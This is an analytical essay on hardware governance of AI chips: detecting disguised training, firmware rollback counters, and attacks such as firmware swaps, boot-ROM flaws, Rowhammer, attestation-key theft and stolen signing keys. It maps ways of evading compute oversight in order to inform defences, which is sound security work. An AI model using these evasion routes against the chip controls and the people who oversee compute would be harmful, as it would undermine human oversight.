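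As a compromise based on the figure of 16, chips could run any program in groups of up to 16 but only approved programs in larger groups. The firmware would have to count connections between chips, but not recognise training. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need almost 20 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so leaving small groups unrestricted would be fairly safe if the operator couldn't secretly join them together.

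Separate modes for training and inference require the same choice. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict certain functions until someone authorises a change of mode, but they don't specify which functions. Even chips designed for inference offer limited assurance. MIRI notes that a determined government might manage to train models on them, though probably inefficiently.

### Telling training from other work

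Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model produces an answer. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, the chip works out how to correct the weights. It then updates the weights, which moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's power use briefly dips. Inference needs only the forward pass. AI work in general has an unusually high share of multiply-and-add instructions, which helps to distinguish it from scientific computing.

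Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using readings such as power, network traffic and memory use, in tests with cooperative users. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work, but several have been done since.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine simple readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their 1,404 runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and mining, as well as 20 kinds of disguised or unusual training. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, they then trained it on all the disguises but one and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy fell to 92.2%, and accuracy on the hardest disguise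 was 43%.

The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a company used 100,000 chips to serve customers, the classifier might wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. An inspector could investigate those cases, but firmware that automatically slowed flagged chips would disrupt the company's service.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can falsify the readings. On current systems, the operator's software collects them and could replay old ones. A firmware update might fix this by signing the readings together with a nonce. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the GPU nor its host. The verifier gives the chip demanding calculations and uses their timing and memory use to infer how busy the chip is, but this does not identify the workload.

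A sensor outside the chip avoids false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised the last figure to at least 98%.

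It isn't clear that firmware could do as well, because most of the useful signal changes up to 20,000 times a second, while the chip's own readings update only tens of times a second. Someone would also have to install an external probe and protect it from tampering.

The best results so far come from recognising permitted workloads and flagging everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector fitted only to recordings of idle time and declared inference. It caught at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways that were absent from the data it was fitted to. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. New permitted programs would probably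 cause more until the verifier had recorded them too.

These experiments make detection look more promising than it did in 2024, but they cover few of the disguises that a government could afford to develop. An operator might also accept training at half speed if the alternative was no training.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, and it often takes most of the computing time.

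Developers can generate answers on one set of chips and train on those answers on another. The chips that generate answers never run a backward pass, so a detector would correctly report inference, and a chip locked in inference mode could still contribute to training. A limit on connection speed wouldn't catch this either, because the answers are only text. The chips do need updated weights periodically, but the fast connection that Scher and Thiergart would allow every 48 hours could deliver them. Waiting that long would slow the training, since the answers would come from an outdated version of the model. A regulator could close this gap by allowing chips to load only weights with an approved hash, but it would then have to approve every legitimate update to a model.

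For chips that alternate between the two jobs, the closest evidence comes from tests of disguises that mix training with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught 80% to 100% of one such mixture without examples of any disguise, and at least 99% when given examples of other disguises. But the inference in their test was a decoy that wasted computing time. In reinforcement learning the inference is useful work, so the operator wastes no computing time by mixing the two. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs did not include reinforcement learning, and the detectors need testing on it before a regulator relies on them.

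### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid users for performing a repetitive calculation. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed, and that the company would sell miners a separate line of products.

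The company described the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware stored on the card. But the limit applied to only one kind of mining. The day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card mined other currencies at full speed.

In March, Nvidia gave software developers and testers a driver containing internal code that removed the mining limit in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the signature checks didn't block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the file, but copies had already spread and had no expiry date. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reports that some of the other mining checks still worked, which made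 the driver less useful to large mining operations.

Nvidia revised its Ethereum throttle in May 2021 and extended it to three more models. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes how the firmware on the new cards refused drivers older than a set version, which shut out drivers without the throttle. Wuebbling, writing for Nvidia in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said the change applied only to newly made cards. Owners of the older, unrestricted models kept their full speed.

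Miners then found flaws in the limiter itself. One mining program recovered about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 another reached 100% on at least one card, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter in two cards released that year. Within weeks of the full bypass, Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that miners could get 90% of full speed from those cards too.

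A new driver restored the limit later that month and cut an RTX 3060's mining speed from 46 million to 25 million calculations a second. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* noted that miners could go back to the previous driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that committed miners would do so, while casual miners would lose mining speed when they updated their drivers to play new games. By October 2022 Ethereum no longer used mining, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* reported that new drivers had stopped applying the limit.

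Nvidia's mistake with the developer driver could happen with AI chips too. If a maker signed one firmware file without the restriction and it leaked, every compatible chip would accept it until the maker raised the minimum version, and an operator could refuse that update. Makers could reduce the risk by signing internal test firmware with a key that only their own test chips accept. The later bypasses suggest that profit could also motivate people to defeat restrictions on AI chips. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, which was enough to keep people working on bypasses for more than a year.

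Recognising AI training is harder than recognising Ethereum mining. Ethereum mining used one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern of memory access, and Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other program by mistake. Training methods vary and change, and they share most of their operations with inference. A partial bypass would also be worth more to an AI developer than to a miner. If the chips still ran 30% slower, mining could become unprofitable, but a 30-day training run would only stretch to 43 days.

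A regulator would have two advantages that Nvidia lacked. Each mining card worked alone, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data, so the regulator could limit their network connections. Installing a published bypass also carried little risk for miners, whereas a large cloud company that did so could lose its supply of new chips.

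## How could an operator return to the old firmware, and what prevents it?

An operator could keep a copy of the firmware from before a governance update and load it again later. The maker signed that copy when it was new, so secure boot accepts it. To refuse it, the chip has to check the firmware's version as well as its signature. Chips do this with a minimum-version counter, which can only increase and sets the oldest version the chip will accept.

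Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, which documents the counter in the company's chips for cars, explains that without the counter, obsolete firmware with known flaws would still pass secure boot.

Cards that support key revocation, such as the H100 NVL, could also block the old firmware by revoking the key that signed it. But this would stop every version signed with that key from loading, including the good ones, and the chip would need protected memory to record the revocation.

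### How the counter works

The maker writes a version number into the signed part of each firmware file, so an operator can't alter it. At start-up, the chip compares the file's number *v* with its counter *c*. If *v* < *c*, the chip rejects the file. Otherwise, it loads the file and, if *v* > *c*, can then raise *c* to *v*.

This number usually isn't the release number that customers see. Nvidia's *OEM-FW Ratchet Configuration* explains that the number goes up after the developers fix security bugs, so several releases can share the same number.

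For simplicity, suppose every release has its own number and a maker sells a chip with the counter at 3. Versions 3 and 4 are ordinary firmware. Version 5 adds a licence check, and installing it raises the counter to 5. Months later, a researcher finds that version 5 sometimes keeps computing after its licence has run out. Version 6 repairs the flaw, and the maker raises the counter again:

| Counter | Versions 3 and 4 (no licence check) | Version 5 (flawed check) | Version 6 (repaired) |
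|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as sold | Load | Loads | Loads |
| 5, after the governance update | Refused | Loads | Loads |
| 6, after the repair | Refused | Refused | Loads |

### Why the counter has to be in fuses

If the counter were stored in ordinary flash memory, an operator could replay an old value, just as they could replay an old record of used licences. They could copy the memory while the counter was at 3, install version 5, and later write the copy back. The chip would read 3 again and accept version 4.

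Fuses prevent this, and Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes the same method for Jetson, the company's small computers for robots and other devices.

Fuses also limit how high the counter can go. In ordinary binary, going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means clearing a bit, which a fuse can't do. Nvidia's car chips therefore count the blown bits, so 32 bits allow only 32 increases. A separate group of 7 bits, which Nvidia sets at the factory, can hold any number from 0 to 127. The chip adds the two values, so one that left the factory at 3 would reach 5 after two increases in the field.

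Other kinds of memory can hold the counter if they make it equally hard to lower. For example, a separate security chip could do this if it accepted only commands to raise the counter and the GPU could detect a substitute chip.

The version check should happen before the old firmware runs. In Nvidia's car chips, the code that loads the main start-up firmware checks that firmware's version first, and the firmware then checks its own version. Firmware for the small Falcon processors, a type also found in Nvidia's GPUs, only checks itself, and the documentation lists the loader's check as "to be determined". A self-check helps only if the old version already contains a sound one, and the maker can't add one to a version that operators have already saved.

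If the maker put the licence check in the main firmware, the counter would have to cover that firmware too. The passage in Nvidia's H100 brief that Petrie relied on describes protection for the firmware stored on the card, but the card loads its main firmware from the host computer at each start. Nvidia dates its ability to revoke old firmware to the Turing and Ampere generations, so the main firmware may well have some protection too. Still, operators can run old drivers with the matching old firmware, which suggests that Nvidia doesn't raise the minimum permitted version with every release.

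### Gaps the counter leaves

The counter can preserve a governance update only after the factory or the operator has installed it. Until then, nothing stops the operator from using the old firmware. A chip running version 4 with its counter at 3, for example, will keep accepting version 4.

Installing version 5 doesn't necessarily raise the counter either. On Nvidia's car chips, the customer must blow an opt-in fuse to allow increases in the field, and only software enforces that choice. If the voltage or temperature is unsuitable for blowing fuses, the chip starts without raising the counter and tries again next time. These chips also have two sets of start-up firmware, and the counter rises only to the lower of the two versions. If one set is version 5 and the other is still version 4, the counter stops at 4 and version 4 continues to load.

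A chip left on version 5 keeps the flaw in its licence check. The maker may have published version 6 long ago, but the counter on that chip is still at 5.

An operator can also exploit a flaw by installing newer firmware. Suppose version 6 is sound but the maker introduces a serious mistake in version 7. Anyone running version 6 can install version 7, because the counter blocks only older firmware. Owners of Nvidia's gaming cards did something similar when they installed a newly released developer driver that removed the mining limit. Petrie points out that one flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose counters are not above it. Petrie proposes testing each version thoroughly and raising the counter past any release that turns out to be flawed, though the counter rises only on chips whose operators install the repair.

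### Proving that the counter has risen

An attestation report that gives only the firmware version is weak evidence of which version the chip will run later. If a chip reports version 6 but its counter is still at 3, the operator can load version 4 at the next restart. If the counter is at 6, the chip cannot load versions 3 to 5 again unless someone defeats the hardware or the start-up code. One reading of the counter can therefore stay useful for the rest of the chip's life.

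Petrie suggested adding the counter to attestation reports as a new field if they currently lack it. The verifier would also have to check that the firmware's measurements matched version 6, since a flawed version might report the counter incorrectly.

On the Ampere cards that Nvidia sold without firmware attestation, the counter would still work, but a remote regulator would have no signed report of its value.

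### Licences only for up-to-date chips

Attestation can show that a chip is still running version 5, but it can't make the operator install version 6. A regulator could refuse to issue new licences until attestation showed the chip was running version 6 with its counter at 6. Petrie's scheme already includes attestation before each new licence, so also checking the version would add little work. With 18-day licences and one spare, a chip left on version 5 would halt within about 37 days.

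That deadline holds only if version 5 still enforces its licences, as it would if the flaw were in the usage log. In the example above, the flaw is in the licence check itself, so the operator may no longer need a licence. A chip still running version 4 never needed one. The regulator could notice that applications for these chips had stopped, or had never begun, and send an inspector. But it would first need to know that the chips existed and where they were.

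If version 6 were unreliable, a strict rule would also force honest operators to choose between servers that crashed and servers that halted. A 60-day grace period would give the maker time to fix the problem, but dishonest operators could exploit version 5 for the same 60 days.

### Compulsory updates

CNAS proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, an up-to-date licence. Users would then have to install firmware fixes to keep using the chip. If the module checked licences independently of the main firmware, an operator couldn't keep the chip running just by exploiting a flaw in version 5's licence check.

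A module in an offline cluster cannot detect that version 6 exists, but every licence could include a minimum firmware version. Licences issued in June might require version 5, and those issued in July version 6. The operator would have to supply the July licence to keep the chip working, and the module would raise the counter before accepting that licence. An operator who refused the update would run out of valid licences.

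CNAS's design mainly concerns future chips. For today's chips, CNAS suggested a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in their hardware security features. Such a prize could bring a flaw like the one in version 5 to light before a smuggler found it, but the fix would still have to be installed on the chips.

Compulsory updates also make a bad release more harmful. At present, a cautious company can wait a month to see whether a new version causes problems for others. With CNAS's module, it might have to install the new version or stop work.

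### Swapping firmware between checks

If the counter is still at 3, an operator can run version 5 for an inspection, use version 4 for three weeks of unlicensed training, and restore version 5 before the next inspection. If the counter is at 5, the operator can switch between version 6 and the flawed version 5 in the same way. Raising the counter to 6 prevents both.

How long a swap takes depends on where the chip's firmware is stored. If the governance function is in a file on the host computer, the operator can replace the file and restart. Rewriting firmware stored in the hardware takes longer. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* gives about 85 minutes for updating the CPU tray of an Nvidia server one component at a time. If the GPUs took a similar time, an operator couldn't restore the approved version within a five-minute deadline. This favours storing governance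 functions in the card's own firmware.

Baker and colleagues combine several defences against swapping. Their workload certificates need permanent secure boot, and they would also put a secure counter in the chip so that an operator couldn't erase part of the chip's history. If the counter rose at every start, readings of 41 on Monday and 43 on Friday would show that the chip had restarted twice. The fixed start-up code would have to do the counting, since version 4 wouldn't. If each count used a fuse from a small supply, restarts would soon use them up.

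Another defence is to query the chips at random times, which works best on a large cluster with an internet connection. For an offline cluster, where queries and replies travel by courier, the minimum-version counter is much more useful because the verifier doesn't have to query a chip while it is running the old firmware.

Baker and colleagues also propose sensors outside the chips. A power meter could show that 1,000 servers had been busy for three weeks when their logs recorded no work. Network taps could record the data that the chips exchanged. Operators could add some of these devices to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially.

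They recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as further layers of verification. These seem well suited to detecting firmware swaps, because someone has to have the firmware changed on every server and then changed back, and a large cluster has many technicians who might notice.

### Why makers and operators want to go back

Most operators who return to older firmware are trying to fix a problem. Nvidia (2025) warns in its update guide for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. A new version can also install correctly and then cause faults. Hopper firmware 1.6.0, for example, made GPUs disappear from the system.

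Sometimes the maker recommends an older version. According to Nvidia's *Downgrading Firmware for Mellanox ConnectX-4 Cards*, an operating system for the company's AI servers automatically installed network-card firmware with a version number ending in 2040, although Nvidia recommended an earlier version ending in 2006. Nvidia corrected its updater, but the updater wouldn't replace newer firmware with older firmware, so owners who already had the newer version had to force the downgrade.

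AMD's update tool for its MI200 AI chips offers rollback as a standard option. The tool comes with the original firmware and five maintenance updates, and the operator can select which version to return to (AMD, 2025).

On Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 systems, operators can't update a GPU's firmware by itself. They have to update the whole GPU tray, which also contains switches and other components. A company undoing a bad change to the switches would normally revert the GPU firmware too, including any licence check in it. If the counter blocked the old GPU firmware, the company might have trouble restoring the switches.

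Makers also have to ration their fuses. With 32 bits, a maker could raise the counter once a quarter for 8 years, or once a month for less than 3 years. Some of the smaller processors in Nvidia's car chips have only 16 bits for increases in the field, enough for 4 years at one a quarter. Once the bits run out, the maker can still release repairs but can no longer use the counter to block the flawed versions. If a licensing scheme used the same spare bits, each increase would leave the chip with one fewer licence.

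Raising the counter too far would be worse, because the chip would refuse every existing firmware version. Nvidia's car chips can lock their fuses during start-up so that malicious software can't raise the counter too far later.

A maker can reduce these problems by delaying the increase in the counter. It might release version 6, let operators test it for two weeks, and raise the counter only if the new version proves stable. Operators could still return to the flawed version 5 during those two weeks, so a regulator would have to decide how long the trial may last.

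The maker can also safely restore older code without lowering the counter, because the counter tracks version numbers, not code. If version 6 repairs the licence check but breaks the power management, the maker can combine the repaired check with version 5's power management and sign the result as version 7.

Nvidia's network cards use a list of forbidden versions instead of a counter. According to Nvidia, the cards' current firmware rejects a new file if its version is on the list. A list can block one dangerous release and leave older, safe ones available, which suits ordinary customers. For governance, however, it would have to include every version that lacked the licence check. It would also need the same protection from replay as a counter, or an operator could restore an earlier, shorter list.

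### Does "not supported" mean "impossible"?

Nvidia's clearest cut-off for Hopper is firmware 1.8.0. Nvidia says that rollback from there to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for Secure AI customers, but doesn't say why. Version 1.8.0 may have raised the counter, so that the chip no longer loads anything older. Or the older firmware may still load but lack something that Secure AI needs.

The second explanation seems somewhat more likely. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list 1.8.0 as the minimum firmware for confidential computing on the H100 and H200, so a customer who went back to an earlier version would no longer meet the requirements. A raised counter would normally affect everyone who had installed version 1.8.0, whereas Nvidia's warning mentions only users of Secure AI. But the warning's wording is too brief to settle the question.

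Elsewhere, Nvidia uses "not supported" differently, to mean that the rollback doesn't work. Its *Known Issues* for the H100 and H200 systems covers the retimers, small chips that clean up and resend signals inside the server. Once the operator has installed bundle 26.07.2, an attempt to return the retimers to an earlier bundle fails, even though their firmware version is the same in both. Nvidia calls this "a design limitation". The *Known Issues* for the B200 reports the same failure from bundle 26.07.1.

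Nvidia says that one update method does not support downgrading BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic. This leaves open whether another method would work. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* says only that customers cannot expect support for downgrading the ConnectX-8 network card below version 40.45.1020.

Nvidia also publishes instructions for downgrading firmware. *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* covers its H100 and H200 systems, and the B200 guide has a chapter with the same title. The instructions don't mention the minimum-version counter. Installing a file and loading it are separate steps, so the server's management software might accept an old file that the GPU then rejects at start-up. The instructions show that Nvidia expects some customers to downgrade, but not that every old version will load.

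A regulator would therefore need more precise information than the release notes provide. For each release, Nvidia would have to state which files the counter covers, what value the release sets it to, and whether the operator can postpone the increase. Independent researchers could then test those statements on real servers.

According to the B200 notes, some early versions of the GPU firmware can't be updated directly to recent ones, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first. If that intermediate version had a known flaw, the maker might still have to keep it available for chips still running the early versions.

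### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo's Switch, a games console launched in 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra X1 chip, brought fuse-based rollback protection to millions of people. Certain system updates blew additional fuses, and older system software would not start if more fuses were blown than that version allowed. Many owners wanted the older software because it had known flaws that let them run their own programs or pirated games.

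In April 2018, two groups of researchers published a flaw in the chip's fixed start-up code, which runs before the signature and fuse checks. Someone with physical access to a console could use the flaw to run unsigned code that skipped both checks, so the blown fuses no longer prevented a return to old firmware. Nintendo had already sold more than 14 million consoles, and it couldn't repair them with an update because their start-up code was read-only. It fixed the flaw in consoles made later, and could still ban modified older ones from its online services.

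The protection had depended on the fixed code containing no serious mistakes, and secure boot on an AI chip depends on the same thing. A similar flaw in the H100 could defeat the licence check and the counter together, and possibly attestation as well, on every H100 already sold. Fewer hobbyists can afford to experiment on an H100 than on a console, so such a flaw might take longer to find, but a government that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

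### Downgrading an updated Windows computer

In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, showed that an attacker with administrator rights could take over the Windows update process and install old components on a fully updated computer. The components were genuine Microsoft files with known flaws. They included parts of the operating system's core, called the kernel, and parts of the isolated area that protects passwords and other secrets. Windows still showed the computer as up to date.

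Windows had relied on its update process to keep old components out, but the attack used that process to install them. This could make thousands of flaws that Microsoft had already fixed exploitable again.

Microsoft repaired the flaw that affected the isolated area. It also published a policy that blocks outdated versions of some protected files. Administrators had to choose to apply the policy, and it could stop a computer from starting with old recovery media. In October 2024 Leviev reported that an administrator could still take over the update process. Microsoft did not regard this as a breach of a security boundary, because administrators already have extensive control over their computers, but it said it was developing further protections.

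That boundary matters more in AI governance, because the operator of a data centre administers its servers and may also be trying to remove the restriction. A chip could not rely on the host's update software to keep old firmware out, or on the host's report of which version it had installed. The chip itself would have to check the counter before loading each file, and the verifier would have to compare the measurements of the files the chip had actually loaded.

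## What can an attacker who holds the chips still do?

Even if the minimum-version counter stops an operator from returning to old firmware, the operator can still look for a flaw in the current firmware or the fixed code beneath it, disturb the hardware while it runs, extract a secret key from the chip, or obtain the maker's signing key. Researchers or criminals have done each of these to commercial products. The damage to a licensing scheme depends mostly on whether breaking one chip makes it easier to break many more.

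### Flaws in signed firmware

Firmware that its maker has approved and signed can still contain mistakes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known flaws, describes one in the system firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer. The flaw, rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker with privileged access make the firmware write outside its allotted memory and possibly run other code. Nine months earlier, ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, had published a notice of a critical flaw in the same computer that gave privileged users access to protected areas of the chip.

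Neither flaw is in a data-centre GPU. Exploiting either one requires privileged access, but the operator of a licensed chip already has that.

A mistake in the signature check itself does more damage, because it can let an attacker load unapproved code. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed such a mistake, called EntrySign, in the way AMD processors check microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. According to TechSpot, AMD's check used a function called AES-CMAC as if it were a hash function. AES-CMAC is safe only while its key stays secret, but AMD had used an example key from public documentation by the US standards agency NIST. With that key, an attacker could construct a second file that matched the signature.

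The attack needed administrator rights but no tampering with the hardware. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects AMD's first- to fifth-generation Zen processors, and fully fixing it requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. An operator who wanted to keep the flaw could decline to install that firmware.

### Flaws in the fixed start-up code

Nobody can repair the code in a chip's read-only memory, as Nintendo learned with the Switch. The Tegra X2, Nvidia's successor to the chip in the Switch, also has a permanent flaw. In a December 2025 talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze describes finding it. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's older Autopilot computers, and gives an attacker the highest level of control over the chip.

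Red Hot Cyber points out that the attack requires physical access and a complicated series of steps, and that the chip dates from 2016. But Katze found the attack without a government laboratory. He began after a friend mentioned in mid-2024 that Magic Leap was switching off the activation servers its headsets needed, which left working devices almost useless.

Katze's motive matters for chip licensing because mandatory activation works much like a licence. If a regulator stopped issuing licences for old chips because its office had closed or its budget had run out, law-abiding owners would also have a reason to look for a bypass, and smugglers could use any bypass they published.

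Both Tegra flaws were in the recovery mode, which lets someone revive a device whose normal firmware has failed. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* describes the Switch's flaw as a buffer overflow, a common programming error in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. A licensed AI chip would also need a way to recover from a failed update, so its maker would have to examine the recovery code especially carefully.

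### Induced faults and false meter readings

An attacker can also make correct code run incorrectly. A voltage glitch, which is a brief disturbance of a chip's power supply, can cause a signature check to pass when it should fail. Petrie and Aarne note that designers can defend against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results. Katze used induced faults to read out the start-up code of one Tegra X2 development kit, which contained the flaw that affected all the others.

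An attacker can cause some faults with software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so intensively that nearby bits change. Researchers at the University of Toronto used this method in GPUBreach, an attack that can lead to a takeover of the whole computer, according to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* listed only two models known to be vulnerable to attacks of this kind, the RTX A6000 workstation card and the RTX 3060 gaming card, and advised owners to turn on error correction. By August 2026 that advice was out of date for the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an attack that defeated error correction and took control of the host computer.

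These results show why firmware shouldn't keep a chip's remaining allowance in ordinary memory. Changing a single bit could turn a balance of 1,000 clock cycles into more than a trillion. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests redundant counters, so that altering one value wouldn't be enough to extend the allowance. The results don't show that an operator could bypass a licence on an H100, because the H100 uses a different type of memory and an operator already controls the host.

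A meter's own maintenance features could also make it vulnerable, especially if the maker built it on the chip's existing performance counters. No AI chip has a governance meter yet, so there is no record of anyone defeating one. The closest case is a flaw in a microcontroller of Nvidia's B300 system, disclosed in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) rates its severity at 5.9 and says an attacker could change values that should have been off limits, which might allow data tampering. NIST's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) classifies the weakness as an internal or debug mode that can override locks. A lock on a usage meter would fail in the same way if a forgotten debug mode could override it.

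### Extracting attestation keys

Attestation depends on private keys that never leave the hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that they could extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, used a device placed between the processor and its memory to record encrypted traffic. The encryption was deterministic, so repeated data produced repeated patterns, which the researchers used to recover secrets. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack worked on fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device at about $1,000.

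The researchers then used the keys against Nvidia's confidential computing. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that a GPU's attestation report isn't tied to the virtual machine using that GPU. An attacker could therefore borrow a valid report from one GPU and present it on behalf of another system. AI workloads could then run unprotected while appearing to pass the checks.

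TEE.fail took keys from CPUs, not from GPUs, so a GPU's signed report about its own firmware is as reliable as before, and a regulator could still use it to check for licensing firmware. If an operator borrowed reports from other GPUs to cover unlicensed ones, the regulator could notice the repeated chip identifiers. The attack does more damage to the host's evidence about which program ran, because an attacker with one stolen Intel key can make even a computer without an Intel processor pass as a protected Intel server.

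According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations, so any data-centre owner could still exploit the weakness.

### Stealing the maker's signing keys

A thief with the maker's private key could sign firmware that has no licence check and give it a version number high enough to pass the minimum-version check. The signature would be valid on every chip that trusts that key.

Nvidia has already lost signing keys for Windows software. In 2022 a group called LAPSUS$ broke into its network and leaked stolen files, including two code-signing certificates. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load the programs because its rules made exceptions for older certificates. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia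 certificates to sign malware* reports that several researchers found suspicious files signed this way. GPU firmware is signed separately, so the breach did not let people load their own code onto Nvidia's chips, but it shows that intruders could reach valuable keys at the company on which most firmware proposals depend.

In 2023, firmware keys leaked from the computer maker MSI. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, counted 27 keys for signing firmware, which affected 57 products, and four keys for Intel's secure-boot system, which affected 116 products. Binarly's chief executive told Duo that such keys are very hard to revoke or change because the hardware contains a fixed hash of them. Keys can also leak without a break-in. In 2025, Binarly found two private keys in a firmware update package for Clevo devices, apparently included by accident, and then found 15 firmware images for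 Gigabyte computers that relied on them.

Nvidia cards with key revocation are better protected than MSI's computers, but the operator has to install the revocation, and one who wanted to load the thief's firmware wouldn't install it. Attestation would help more, provided the chip measured the firmware before running it, because the firmware's hash would match no reference value.

A regulator would also have keys to protect. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that anyone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Besides requiring several signatures on each licence, it recommends backing up the keys in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

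### How costs grow with the number of chips

A simple model shows why the number of chips matters. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *v* for each chip, using it on *n* chips costs *F* + *vn*. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Finding a software flaw costs $5 million, and using it costs $10 a chip. Setting up a physical attack costs $1 million, and each chip then costs $20,000 in labour and ruined hardware.

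| Chips unlocked | Software flaw: total | Per chip | Physical attack: total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.0 million | $50,010 | $3.0 million | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $5.1 million | $510 | $201 million | $20,100 |
| 100,000 | $6.0 million | $60 | $2.0 billion | $20,010 |

With these figures, the physical attack is cheaper than the software flaw for up to about 200 chips. For 100,000 chips, the number O'Gara and colleagues give for some of the largest training systems, it costs more than 300 times as much.

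Unlocking the chips would also be slow. If a technician needed a day for each chip, a team of 50 would take 200 working days to unlock 10,000 chips and about eight years to unlock 100,000. By then the first chips would be badly out of date.

An attacker may still need to physically attack only one chip if the result applies to others. Katze needed to induce faults in only one development kit, because every Tegra X2 contained the same code. With TEE.fail, an attacker can use one extracted key to sign attestations for many machines. A maker therefore has to ensure that opening one chip reveals nothing useful about the rest, for instance by giving each chip its own key. Even then, an attacker could read the shared code and look for a flaw in it.

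Someone who needs only 100 chips might be able to afford an attack that costs $20,000 a chip. That is enough chips to run a capable model but far too few to train one of the largest. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

### How much security is enough?

The answer depends on the attacker. Ansari divides adversaries by their resources:

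| Adversary | Likely attacks | Security needed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence fees or reporting duties | Altering firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising workloads, exploiting errors in the licence check | Signed firmware and strict secure boot, so that cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded groups in countries with lax enforcement | Voltage glitches, and inferring secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals | Circuits hardened against these attacks, so that cheating still costs more than complying |
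| States with specialised chip laboratories | Editing or probing circuits, and planting a weakness during design or manufacture | Physical evidence that inspectors can find, and checks on the supply chain |

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a weakness planted at the factory, because it would be present in a whole production run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. However, Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as a problem that still needs research.

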